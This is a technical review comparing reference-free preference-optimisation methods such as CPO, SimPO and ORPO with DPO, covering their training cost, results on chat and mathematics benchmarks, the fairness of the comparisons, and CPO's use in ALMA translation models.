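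HyPO uses summed log-probabilities, so a pair can count as pessimistic just because the preferred output is longer. SimPO training raises averages and does not aim to make the sums positive, which may explain part of the persistent 45%. Yuan and colleagues chose not to normalise by length because the results are sensitive to the settings that normalisation requires. They also identify mislabelled pairs as a risk. If the reference model rightly favours the output labelled as rejected, DPO's offset softens the error, but HyPO removes that protection.

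The size of the effect also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy margin must exceed the reference margin by 20 before the DPO weight falls to 0.12. That is a large gap for a one-sentence translation but quite possible for a chat response of several hundred tokens.

### How much memory and time does it save?

Xu and colleagues count models and forward passes to conclude that DPO doubles the resources needed for training. A forward pass runs the text through a model to get its probabilities. Hong and colleagues argue the same way for ORPO, which needs two forward passes per pair where DPO needs four. These counts are correct, but they leave out the backward pass, which computes the gradient and is needed only for the policy.

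Removing the reference model cuts the computation in a training step by about a quarter. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so the policy, which runs both, uses three times as much as the reference model, which only runs forward. Many trainers also repeat the policy's forward pass to save memory, and the saving in computation then falls to about a fifth. Removing the reference model also reduces memory use by about 11%, before counting the memory for intermediate results. Full fine-tuning with the standard Adam optimiser commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state, and a frozen reference model adds only 2 bytes.

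The one direct measurement agrees well with this. When Meng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time and 10% less memory per GPU than a plain implementation of DPO, which is a worthwhile saving but far less than half.

Adapters change the picture. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the adapter. Switching the adapter off gives back the original model, so the reference model needs no second copy. An older version of the documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes three options for a model that already has an adapter from fine-tuning:

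- Load the whole model twice, which works but is "very inefficient".
- Merge the old adapter into the model, train a new one on top and switch it off for the reference pass. This adds almost no memory, but merging can cost some quality if the model's weights are stored at low precision.
- Load the old adapter twice, train one copy and keep the other as the reference. The extra memory is about the size of one adapter.

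Xu and colleagues used LoRA, training 12 million adapter parameters on a model with 13 billion. At two bytes per parameter, a second copy of the model takes 26 GB and a second copy of the adapter takes 24 MB. They could therefore have avoided the doubled memory they attribute to DPO by sharing the frozen model and copying only the adapter. DPO would still need the extra forward pass. That pass is perhaps a third of the computation, a larger share than in full fine-tuning, because the backward pass takes less computation when most weights are frozen.

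Lambert's remedy for a fixed dataset is to compute the reference log-probabilities before training. This leaves only one number to store per pair, or about a quarter of a megabyte for the 61,000 or so pairs in UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues concede that DPO would then match SimPO's memory use, but say that this was not standard practice. Hugging Face's trainer now offers it as a single option, still off by default. Precomputing saves no computation if the policy sees each pair only once, as in the CPO and SimPO experiments, but it saves time when training makes several passes through the data or when several runs share the same reference model.

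| Handling of the reference model | Extra memory during training | Extra forward passes | Possible with fresh samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second full copy | All the model's weights | At every step | Yes |
| Second copy in 8-bit precision | About half as much | At every step | Yes |
| Adapter switched off or loaded twice | None, or one adapter | At every step | Yes |
| Log-probabilities computed in advance | Almost none | Once per pair | No |
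| No reference model | None | None | Yes |

The 8-bit option, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes, makes the reference margins slightly less exact.

Hugging Face's trainer does not allow reference log-probabilities to be computed in advance for streamed data or for a reference model that changes during training, which Lanchantin and colleagues needed for mathematics. In online training with adapters, the reference passes take hardly any extra memory, and they often take much less time than generating and judging the outputs. Dropping the reference model to save time and memory therefore makes most sense for full fine-tuning on fresh samples, where a second set of weights has to stay in memory.

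## Outside translation, what is lost or gained without a reference model?

Dropping the reference model saves only a modest amount of time and memory, so whether it is worthwhile depends mainly on the quality of the resulting policy. On chat benchmarks, that quality depends on what else changes in the loss. Among methods without a reference model, CPO and ORPO usually did worse than DPO, while SimPO did better. SimPO's averaging of log-probabilities over tokens seems to explain much of its advantage. Studies that tuned the methods more evenly found that SimPO had a smaller lead over DPO or none.

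### SimPO against DPO, CPO and ORPO

Meng and colleagues compared the methods in 2024 on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a "Base" and an "Instruct" setting. In the Base settings, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on about 200,000 conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. In the Instruct settings, they started from the developers' chat models and trained them on their own answers to UltraFeedback's prompts, ranked by PairRM.

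They evaluated the policies mainly on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. Arena-Hard has 500 harder, more technical questions and uses the same judge, but does not correct for length. Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, in per cent.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
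|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| CPO | 9.8 / 5.8 | 23.8 / 22.6 | 12.3 / 11.6 | 28.9 / 28.8 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

(The paper's main table and its appendix disagree on CPO in the Base settings, by up to six points. The figures here are the appendix's.)

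SimPO beat DPO in all four settings, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by 1.2 to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 was about as large with self-generated pairs as with UltraFeedback's. CPO and ORPO also have no reference model, but they trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 in every setting, so dropping the reference model can't be the whole reason for SimPO's success. Both beat DPO on Arena-Hard with Mistral-Instruct, where CPO scored highest. But CPO's responses there were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours longer responses.

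ORPO had looked stronger in its own paper. Hong and colleagues reported an AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of 6.4% for the small model Phi-2 after ORPO, against 0.8% after SFT and DPO. Their best Mistral model reached 12.2%, against 11.0% for Zephyr, a public Mistral model trained with SFT and DPO. The standard errors are about one point, so that difference could easily be chance. For Llama-2, their DPO baseline produced outputs they could not evaluate, which they count in ORPO's favour. But the SFT model had the same problem before DPO began, so the problem may come from how they trained the baseline.

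### Which ingredient did the work?

SimPO drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities and adds a constant margin $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues tested several combinations of these changes on the Mistral models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

| Reference model | Log-probabilities | Constant margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
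| Yes (DPO) | Summed | No | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| Yes | Summed | Yes | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Yes | Averaged | No | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| No | Summed | Yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| No | Averaged | No | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| No (SimPO) | Averaged | Yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |

The rows allow four comparisons in which only the reference model differs. In three of them, removing the reference model lowered the score by between 3 and 4 points. In the fourth, which used averaged log-probabilities and Mistral-Instruct's self-generated pairs, removing it raised the score by 9 points.

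Averaging the log-probability over the response's length mattered most. Without it, SimPO's policies produced long, repetitive text and scored below DPO on both Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct. Adding it to DPO brought Mistral-Base almost level with SimPO but made Mistral-Instruct worse. Meng and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data, because length is strongly tied to preference in the UltraFeedback pairs used for Mistral-Base, while preferred and rejected responses have similar lengths in the self-generated pairs used for Mistral-Instruct.

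That explanation may not hold for other models. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) added components to DPO one at a time, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and self-generated pairs. Averaging raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3%, so it can help DPO on self-generated data too. A constant margin gave no improvement, with or without averaging. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SimPO's margin substitutes for the reference model, which would explain why the margin doesn't help when the reference model is kept.

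They also tried keeping part of the reference model. Their loss multiplies the reference margin, computed from averages, by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and adds a constant that shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. The loss is SimPO at $\alpha=0$ and DPO with averaging at $\alpha=1$. An intermediate value did better than either of these and raised the 44.3% to 47.5%.

The evidence for a partial reference is still weak. A more carefully tuned SimPO scored 48.4% in the same paper. The full RainbowPO recipe, which also weights each pair by how uncertain the model is about its tokens, scored 51.7%, compared with 50.5% without the partial reference. When Llama-3-70B was the judge, the version without the partial reference did slightly better. Zhao and colleagues also chose at least some settings by performance on the benchmark they report, which tends to inflate the score of the method with the most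 settings.

### Mathematics suffers with or without a reference model

If the reference model protected a policy's existing abilities, SimPO should damage them more than DPO does. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, neither method changed the scores of Meng and colleagues' models by much more than a point. Losses were much larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

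| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

SimPO did clearly worse than DPO in two settings and about the same in the other two. CPO and ORPO also have no reference model, but they mostly kept or improved the starting model's accuracy. Both include an NLL term on the preferred output.

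A likely reason is that, without this term, training can make the preferred output less probable. This is especially harmful in mathematics, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by a single token. Meng and colleagues found that as $\gamma$ increased, the average log-probability of preferred responses fell, while chat quality improved at first and then declined.

The NLL term protects mathematical performance but sharply lowers chat quality. Meng and colleagues added it to SimPO in a later version of the Llama-3-Instruct experiment, which used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to rank the pairs. GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. Zhao and colleagues saw a smaller drop of 4.4 points when they added the term to DPO with averaging.

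Lowering the learning rate is a milder fix. The table shows results for SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from a follow-up test, which used a different evaluation method that gives higher GSM8K scores.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

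Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the chat score by 9 points but lowered the mathematics score by 20. Anyone who chose the rate by AlpacaEval 2.0 alone would have picked the most damaging one, and Meng and colleagues released that checkpoint. They found no such trade-off with Gemma-2-9B, where SimPO raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 51.1% to 72.4% (DPO reached 67.8%) and GSM8K accuracy stayed at about 88%. After SimPO training, the model also rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where real users vote. The change in ranking is good evidence that SimPO improved the model, but it doesn't compare SimPO with DPO.

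The reference model keeps the policy closer to its starting point. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) found that SimPO moved further from the SFT model than DPO with averaging. But staying close does not rule out overoptimisation. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) constructs simple decision problems in which both DPO and SimPO provably settle on a policy clearly worse than the best one.

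### Changing the reference model instead of removing it

HyPO keeps the reference model but doesn't use it on pairs where that model gives the rejected output a higher probability than the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues tested it on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, again in Base and Instruct versions. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
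|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| CPO | 13.1 | 34.9 | 22.3 | 38.1 |
| SimPO | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| HyPO, full recipe | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |
| HyPO, ordinary reference model | not reported | not reported | 29.3 | 45.3 |

The full recipe also came first on Arena-Hard in every setting, and it beat DPO and SimPO on two further models, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. But its reference model was trained with SimPO, so its lead over SimPO depends partly on SimPO itself. With the ordinary starting checkpoint as the reference, HyPO scored slightly below SimPO on both Llama-3 models, although its raw win rates were a little higher. The main comparison does not include plain DPO with the SimPO-trained reference, which would show how much the better reference contributes by itself. When Yuan and colleagues trained HyPO and DPO with otherwise identical settings,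 HyPO won 55.9% of direct comparisons, a modest improvement.

*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, Findings of EACL 2026) replaces the reference model with a classifier. The method aims to keep the trained policy close to the policy that generated the preferred responses and away from the one that generated the rejected responses. Neither of those two policies is directly available, so the researchers train a classifier to tell preferred responses from rejected ones and use its output to set a separate offset for each pair.

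Suppose the classifier gives the chosen response an 80% chance of being preferred and the rejected response a 30% chance. The offset is the difference between the log odds, $\log(0.8/0.2)-\log(0.3/0.7)\approx2.2$. If the classifier gives both responses the same chance, the offset is zero. The policy therefore has to separate clear-cut pairs by a wider margin than doubtful ones, whereas SimPO uses the same margin for all pairs.

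With averaging, IRPO beat DPO on length-controlled win rate in all four settings, by 2 to 6 points. SimPO beat IRPO in three of the four. The exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct with pairs ranked by ArmoRM, where IRPO scored 52.3% and SimPO 50.7%. IRPO's main attraction is that it has no $\gamma$ to tune. It did not prevent the loss of accuracy in mathematics. GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.1% to 56.4% with IRPO, 56.6% with SimPO and 51.2% with DPO.

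### How fair are the comparisons?

Researchers usually try more hyperparameter settings for SimPO than for DPO. Meng and colleagues list three values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for DPO, or 12 combinations. For SimPO they list two values of $\beta$, six of $\gamma$ and the same four learning rates, or 48. If they tried them all, SimPO's reported score is the best of four times as many runs, which would give it an advantage even if the two methods were equally good. The best $\gamma$ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across their four settings, so a user with a new model can't simply copy a value.

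This search can take far more time than dropping the reference model saves. In Jang and colleagues' measurements, one SimPO run took 1.5 hours and one DPO run took 2, but they searched 18 settings for SimPO and three for DPO, for totals of 27 hours and 6. They found SimPO very sensitive to $\gamma$. *A Practical Analysis* reports that SimPO and DPO with averaging scored higher than plain DPO on average across a grid of settings, while the best scores of all three were nearly identical. These findings are compatible, since a method's results can vary a lot and still be better on average. If both hold, SimPO is more useful to someone who can do only a few runs than to someone who can tune DPO thoroughly.

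Training length also matters. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, SimPO led DPO by 10 points after one pass through the data. Two more passes and further tuning improved DPO's score but hardly changed SimPO's, so the lead fell to under 5 points. Meng and colleagues had used a single pass for every method, after preliminary tests in which it generally worked best.

The same method can also score very differently in different papers. On Mistral-Base, DPO scored 15.1% in Meng and colleagues' paper and 22.6% in Yuan and colleagues', a larger difference than SimPO's lead in either paper. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods.

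Correcting for response length reduces one reported gain over DPO and increases another. Jang and colleagues advertise a gain of up to 15.4 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0. That is the gain in raw win rate for the version of IRPO without averaging, and it falls to 2.7 points in the same setting after the correction. On Llama-3-Instruct, with pairs ranked by ArmoRM, SimPO and DPO have the same raw win rate of 47.5%, and SimPO leads by 5.5 points only after the correction, because its responses are shorter. Zhao and colleagues likewise found raw win rates within a point of each other once they had tuned both methods. SimPO's benefit on this model seems to be shorter answers of similar quality rather than better answers.

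### Replications from 2025 and 2026

In the most careful comparison, the reference model made little difference. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained every method with the same pipeline, including a separate SFT stage, and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. They tested Llama and Mistral models on chat and a 3-billion-parameter Llama on Reddit summaries, and checked the main result on mathematics with Qwen models. After tuning, all methods performed about as well as DPO or worse.

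Results depended less on whether a method scored outputs relative to a reference model or by their odds than on whether its loss compares the two outputs in a pair, as DPO, SimPO and ORPO all do, or pushes each one up or down separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues also improved ORPO by moving its fine-tuning into a separate stage and adding a $\beta$ parameter. The single-stage design, which was ORPO's original reason for having no reference model, therefore seems to limit its performance.

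*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants, including CPO, SimPO and ORPO, on GSM8K. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each method, using pairs the model had generated itself. No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%, but its gain missed the strict significance threshold required for so many comparisons, so the study does not prove that the methods are equal. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, at 38.2%. At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO scored higher than DPO, at 85.8% compared with 83.9%.

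Li attributes this reversal to model size, but the settings make SimPO's low scores hard to interpret. Every method used $\beta=0.1$, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2 to 2.5 for SimPO. At 0.1, SimPO's weight on a pair barely falls as the policy learns to favour the preferred output. With Li's $\gamma$ of 0.5, the weight is 0.62 when the two outputs have equal average log-probabilities and still 0.60 when the preferred one leads by 1 per token. Training therefore keeps trying to widen the gap in pairs that the policy already separates well.

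The choice of loss also mattered much less outside the training task. Five methods that differed by 19 points on GSM8K were within 0.6 points of each other on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, and within 0.5 on three tests of general reasoning. Part of the spread on GSM8K came from whether the model put its answer in the expected format.

### What open recipes use

Some open post-training recipes have borrowed SimPO's averaging. *AlphaPO* (2025) says it inspired a change in Tülu, a family of openly documented models. The 2026 recipes for LLM-jp-4 and OffSeeker use DPO. These are only a few examples, and many developers now use reinforcement learning on fresh samples instead. In Li's experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a form of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for fine-tuning on correct solutions and 49.1% for DPO in this set of runs.

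## How does contrastive preference optimisation improve translation?

CPO did better in translation than it later did on chat benchmarks. Xu and colleagues applied it to ALMA-13B, an open translation model, and raised its automatic scores to about GPT-4's level for translation between English and five other languages. Most of the gain seems to come from the NLL term and the choice of training pairs, and there is only weak evidence that removing the reference model helped.

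### Why fine-tuning seemed to have reached a ceiling

ALMA began as Llama 2, a general model trained mostly on English text. Its developers trained it further on a large amount of text in other languages, then fine-tuned it on a small set of human reference translations. It translated better than GPT-3.5 but worse than GPT-4 and the winners of the WMT competitions. Xu and colleagues suspected that training it to imitate human translations was now limiting the quality of its translations.

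To check, they compared the human text in FLORES-200, a benchmark of professionally translated sentences, with translations by ALMA and GPT-4. The comparison covered 2,009 sentences in each direction between English and each of German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. They scored everything with two quality-estimation metrics, XCOMET and KIWI-XXL (a 10-billion-parameter version of CometKiwi).

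| | KIWI-XXL | Scores above the human text | XCOMET | Scores above the human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Into English** | | | | |
| Human text | 85.3 | | 88.8 | |
| ALMA-13B | 88.3 | 73% | 92.7 | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 79% | 94.7 | 54% |
| **Out of English** | | | | |
| Human text | 87.9 | | 94.4 | |
| ALMA-13B | 85.6 | 42% | 93.1 | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 87.3 | 49% | 94.2 | 38% |

Both models scored much higher than the human translations into English. For translations out of English, the human versions scored slightly higher on average, but the models did better on a third to a half of the sentences.

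Part of this asymmetry comes from how the benchmark was made. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) explain in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* that every sentence comes from an English Wikimedia site and that professional translators translated it into the other languages. So for translation into English, the reference translation is actually the English original, and the source is a translation of it. Where the translator simplified or misread the English, a metric that compares outputs only with the source will penalise the original for the mismatch, but not a machine translation that follows the source closely.

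This seems to have happened with the Martelly sentence. Xu and colleagues fault the human version for leaving "CEP" unexplained, but the previous sentence spells it out in the passage reprinted in Tanzer's (2024) *Fingerspelling within Sign Language Translation*. The Chinese source has a worse fault, since in it Martelly is selected for the electoral council for the fifth time. Martelly was Haiti's president, and the councils were formed during his presidency, according to CEPR's *A Look at the New Provisional Electoral Council*, though it counts four by early 2015, not five. The Chinese translator probably misunderstood the English, and GPT-4 faithfully translated the mistake, whereas the human sentence is correct.

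Machine translation also looks better to human raters when the source text is itself a translation. In an experiment in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), raters clearly preferred human to machine translation when the Chinese source was original, but had no significant preference when it had been translated from English. Automatic judges may have a further bias towards literal translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) offers two possible readings of its rankings, one of which is that a language model judging without a human reference translation penalises the freer choices of people who translate from scratch.

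Still, translated sources can't be the whole explanation. WMT has used only original source texts since 2019, yet on its 2021 and 2022 test sets ALMA outscored the human translations into English by 1.4 points on KIWI-XXL, compared with 3.0 on FLORES. Human translations also contain many errors. In the 2020 study, a bilingual reader found at least one error in 81 of 150 sentences translated by a professional, compared with 118 translated by the machine. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that when professional annotators compared human translations with machine output, the human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. So Xu and colleagues were right to doubt that human translations are a gold standard, but FLORES exaggerates the problem for translation into English.

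### From three candidates to one preference pair

For each FLORES source sentence, Xu and colleagues collected the human-written text, a translation by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B. They averaged the KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scores of each version, labelled the highest-scoring one preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected, and discarded the third. Ten translation directions with 2,009 sentences each gave about 20,000 pairs. About 2,000 more pairs came from people who had compared Google Translate with GPT-4 on English sentences translated into German and Chinese.

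To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the average scores for the Martelly sentence are 76 for the English original, 89 for ALMA's translation and 93 for GPT-4's. GPT-4's translation becomes the preferred output, the original becomes the rejected one, and ALMA's is not used.

Now suppose ALMA assigns a log-probability of −14 to the preferred output and −24 to the rejected one. The policy margin is 10. With $\beta=0.1$, the two parts of the CPO loss are

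$$-\log\sigma(0.1\times 10)\approx 0.31,\qquad -\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=14$$

The preference term has a weight of $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$, so it pushes the two log-probabilities apart with a strength of only 0.027 each. The NLL term raises the preferred output's log-probability with a strength of 1, or about 0.04 if the training code averages it over about 25 tokens. Either way, the update makes ALMA more likely to write GPT-4's sentence and a little less likely to write the original. In this example, that trains ALMA to translate an incorrect Chinese text faithfully.

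The preferred output was often ALMA's own. In Xu and colleagues' breakdown by origin, which appears to count the preferred outputs, ALMA supplied between 31% (Russian) and 46% (German), GPT-4 between 35% and 44%, and the human text between 17% and 27%. ALMA therefore learns partly from its own outputs and partly from a stronger teacher.

Training changed only a small adapter. It made a single pass through the data in batches of 128 pairs, which took only about 170 updates, and produced ALMA-13B-R.

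### Results on WMT'21 to WMT'23

The main tests used WMT'21 for Icelandic and WMT'22 for the other four languages. The table gives averages over the five languages in each direction. All training methods start from ALMA-13B and use the same preference data.

| | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference translation | 83.47 | 92.85 | 80.10 | 85.77 |
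| WMT winners | 84.81 | 93.78 | 81.19 | 87.13 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| ALMA-13B | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred outputs | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO with NLL term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO (ALMA-13B-R) | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

When translating out of English, CPO raised ALMA's KIWI-XXL score by 3.1 points, enough to pass both GPT-4 and the WMT winners. DPO and plain fine-tuning on the preferred outputs slightly lowered it. When translating into English, CPO raised the score by only 0.9 points, and the resulting model, ALMA-13B-R, finished just behind GPT-4. In this direction, plain fine-tuning achieved about half of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL and 70% of its gain on XCOMET.

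Small differences on these scales mean little. Xu and colleagues use estimates from earlier work, in which a KIWI-XXL difference of 1.24 points between two systems agrees with human judgement about 80% of the time. By the same estimates, CPO's improvement in translation out of English would agree more than 90% of the time. For translation into English, its 0.44-point lead over plain fine-tuning would agree only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

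The success of plain fine-tuning into English fits the FLORES comparison. Machine translations into English scored well above the human text, so better targets alone could improve the model. For translation out of English, fine-tuning offered less new material, because the human text was already competitive and ALMA had trained on part of it before.

CPO also raised the average KIWI-XXL score on WMT'23, which covered German, Chinese and Russian, from 76.0 to 79.0. The WMT winners scored 77.7, and TowerInstruct, another open translation model, scored 77.2. The gain was again much larger out of English (4.8 points) than into it (1.1 points). A 7-billion-parameter version of ALMA also improved on the main tests, by 2.5 points out of English and 0.9 into it.

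### Which ingredient did the work?

Xu and colleagues first tested the preference term and the NLL term of the CPO loss separately. Removing either one lowered the scores in both translation directions. The terms therefore work better together, but this test doesn't separate the effect of the NLL term from the effect of having no reference model.

An experiment in their appendix comes closer, because it adds the NLL term to DPO and keeps the reference model. For translation out of English, this raised DPO's KIWI-XXL score by 2.7 points, and then dropping the reference model added another 1.0. For translation into English, the gains were 1.1 and 0.01 points. The NLL term therefore accounts for most of the gap between DPO and CPO out of English, and virtually all of it into English.

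The remaining one-point gap in translation out of English is hard to interpret. By the estimates above, a difference of that size would agree with human judgement about 75% of the time. Xu and colleagues reported one score per loss and used the default $\beta$ of 0.1, so a better-tuned DPO with the NLL term might have closed the gap. Theorem 1 doesn't settle this either, because its bound is loose. The experiment does support the more modest claim that CPO can drop the reference model without losing quality.

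Neither fine-tuning nor DPO alone improved ALMA's translations out of English, but combining them raised its score by 2.1 points. A likely reason is that fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to avoid bad translations, and DPO doesn't keep it close to good ones.

The choice of rejected outputs also matters. Xu and colleagues replaced each one with a damaged copy of the preferred output, deleting words with 15% probability and swapping neighbouring words with 30% probability. For translation out of English, the KIWI-XXL score fell from 85.74 to 83.13, which removed most of CPO's gain. For translation into English, it fell only from 82.43 to 82.18.

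Damaged text is probably too easy to reject. ALMA would almost never write a sentence with missing and jumbled words, so the policy margin is large from the start and the preference term has little effect. For instance, a margin of 40 gives a weight of 0.018 at $\beta=0.1$. A fluent translation with a small omission is much closer to what ALMA might produce.

Leaving out one machine's translations at a time gave similar results. Removing ALMA's own translations from the candidates noticeably lowered scores for translation out of English, while removing GPT-4's lowered scores for translation into English. One possible explanation is that ALMA needed training on its own mistakes to translate into other languages, but benefited more from better examples when translating into English. This would fit the results on fresh samples in chat, where training worked better when the pairs contained outputs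 that the policy was likely to produce.

The human labels made almost no difference. Leaving them out changed the average KIWI-XXL score for translation from English by 0.01 points and improved the score for translation into English by 0.12. Xu and colleagues blame the high number of ties, 485 out of 2,112 comparisons, and possible bias among the annotators, who sometimes favoured Google Translate where the researchers thought GPT-4 was better. But the labels covered only two of the ten directions and made up less than a tenth of the data, so a large effect was unlikely. Quality-estimation metrics might also miss improvements that people notice.

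### Better translations or better scores?

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to choose the training pairs and to evaluate the results. Training could therefore have raised ALMA's scores on these metrics without improving its translations. They offer several replies to this objection.

The gains carry over between metrics. The researchers rebuilt the dataset with KIWI-XXL alone and with XCOMET alone, and retrained the model on each version. Both models improved on both metrics by similar amounts. Each scored 0.1 to 0.4 points higher on the metric used to choose its data, so bias towards a single metric exists but is small. The two metrics belong to the same family, and the test can't detect a bias they share. For example, neither metric could have detected the error in the Martelly sentence.

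A second, weak reply is that metric bias is hard to exploit, since DPO and plain fine-tuning on the same data failed to raise the scores. In fact, fine-tuning did raise the scores for translation into English, and DPO raised them in both directions once it included the NLL term. A training method that is better at raising a score may also be better at exploiting the metric's bias.

Results were mixed on metrics that use a human reference translation. BLEURT, a neural metric from outside the COMET family, rose by 1.0 points for translation from English and 0.8 for translation into English. COMET-22 rose by 0.7 and 0.6 respectively. But BLEU fell from 31.9 to 27.0 for translation from English and barely changed for translation into English.

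Xu and colleagues respond that BLEU is outdated. It does penalise unusual wording, but that doesn't fully explain the drop in ALMA's score, because GPT-4 also words things in its own way and scored 33.2. After CPO, ALMA's wording was further from that of human translators than before, and further than GPT-4's. The two neural metrics make it unlikely that quality fell, but the drop in BLEU suggests that training changed ALMA's style as well as its accuracy.

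The best evidence comes from human ratings. Four bilingual speakers scored English translations of 400 Chinese sentences without knowing which model had written each one. On their scale, 4 means minor problems and 6 means perfect. The average score rose from 4.86 for ALMA-13B to 5.16 for ALMA-13B-R. ALMA-13B-R's translation was better for 37.5% of the sentences, worse for 22.2% and tied for the rest, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

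So CPO training did improve translation from Chinese into English. KIWI-XXL rose by 2.8 points in that direction, and by no more than 0.8 in any other direction into English. Plain fine-tuning had already raised the Chinese-English score by 1.6 points, but the raters didn't see the fine-tuned model's translations, so the human evaluation didn't test whether CPO was better than fine-tuning. There was no human evaluation of translation out of English, where the metrics showed the largest gains but BLEU fell. A later re-examination, *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024), varied both the candidates and the metrics.

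### How ALMA-R compares with newer systems

By 2025, ALMA-13B-R was no longer competitive with the best models. *M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on WMT'23 alongside newer systems. The paper's overall average includes Japanese, which was not one of ALMA-R's languages, so the table averages only the four directions between English and German or Chinese.

| | XCOMET, average of four directions |
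|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.5 |
| GemmaX2-28-9B with M2PO | 89.2 |
| GPT-4o | 89.0 |
| GemmaX2-28-9B with CPO | 88.3 |
| GemmaX2-28-9B with fine-tuning | 88.0 |
| GemmaX2-28-9B | 87.5 |
| TowerInstruct-13B | 87.1 |
| ALMA-13B-R | 87.1 |

GemmaX2-28-9B, an open translation model with fewer parameters, scored higher than ALMA-13B-R even before preference training. CPO raised its score by 0.8 points, but simply fine-tuning it on the best candidates gave more than half of that gain. M2PO, which keeps the CPO loss but uses several pairs per source sentence and penalises missing or invented content when ranking them, did better than both.

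ALMA-13B-R scored lower in this test than in its own paper, especially from English into German (84.0 compared with 89.8). Its lead over TowerInstruct also disappeared. The two papers may have used different versions of TowerInstruct or different test procedures, so it is safer to compare systems within one table than across papers.

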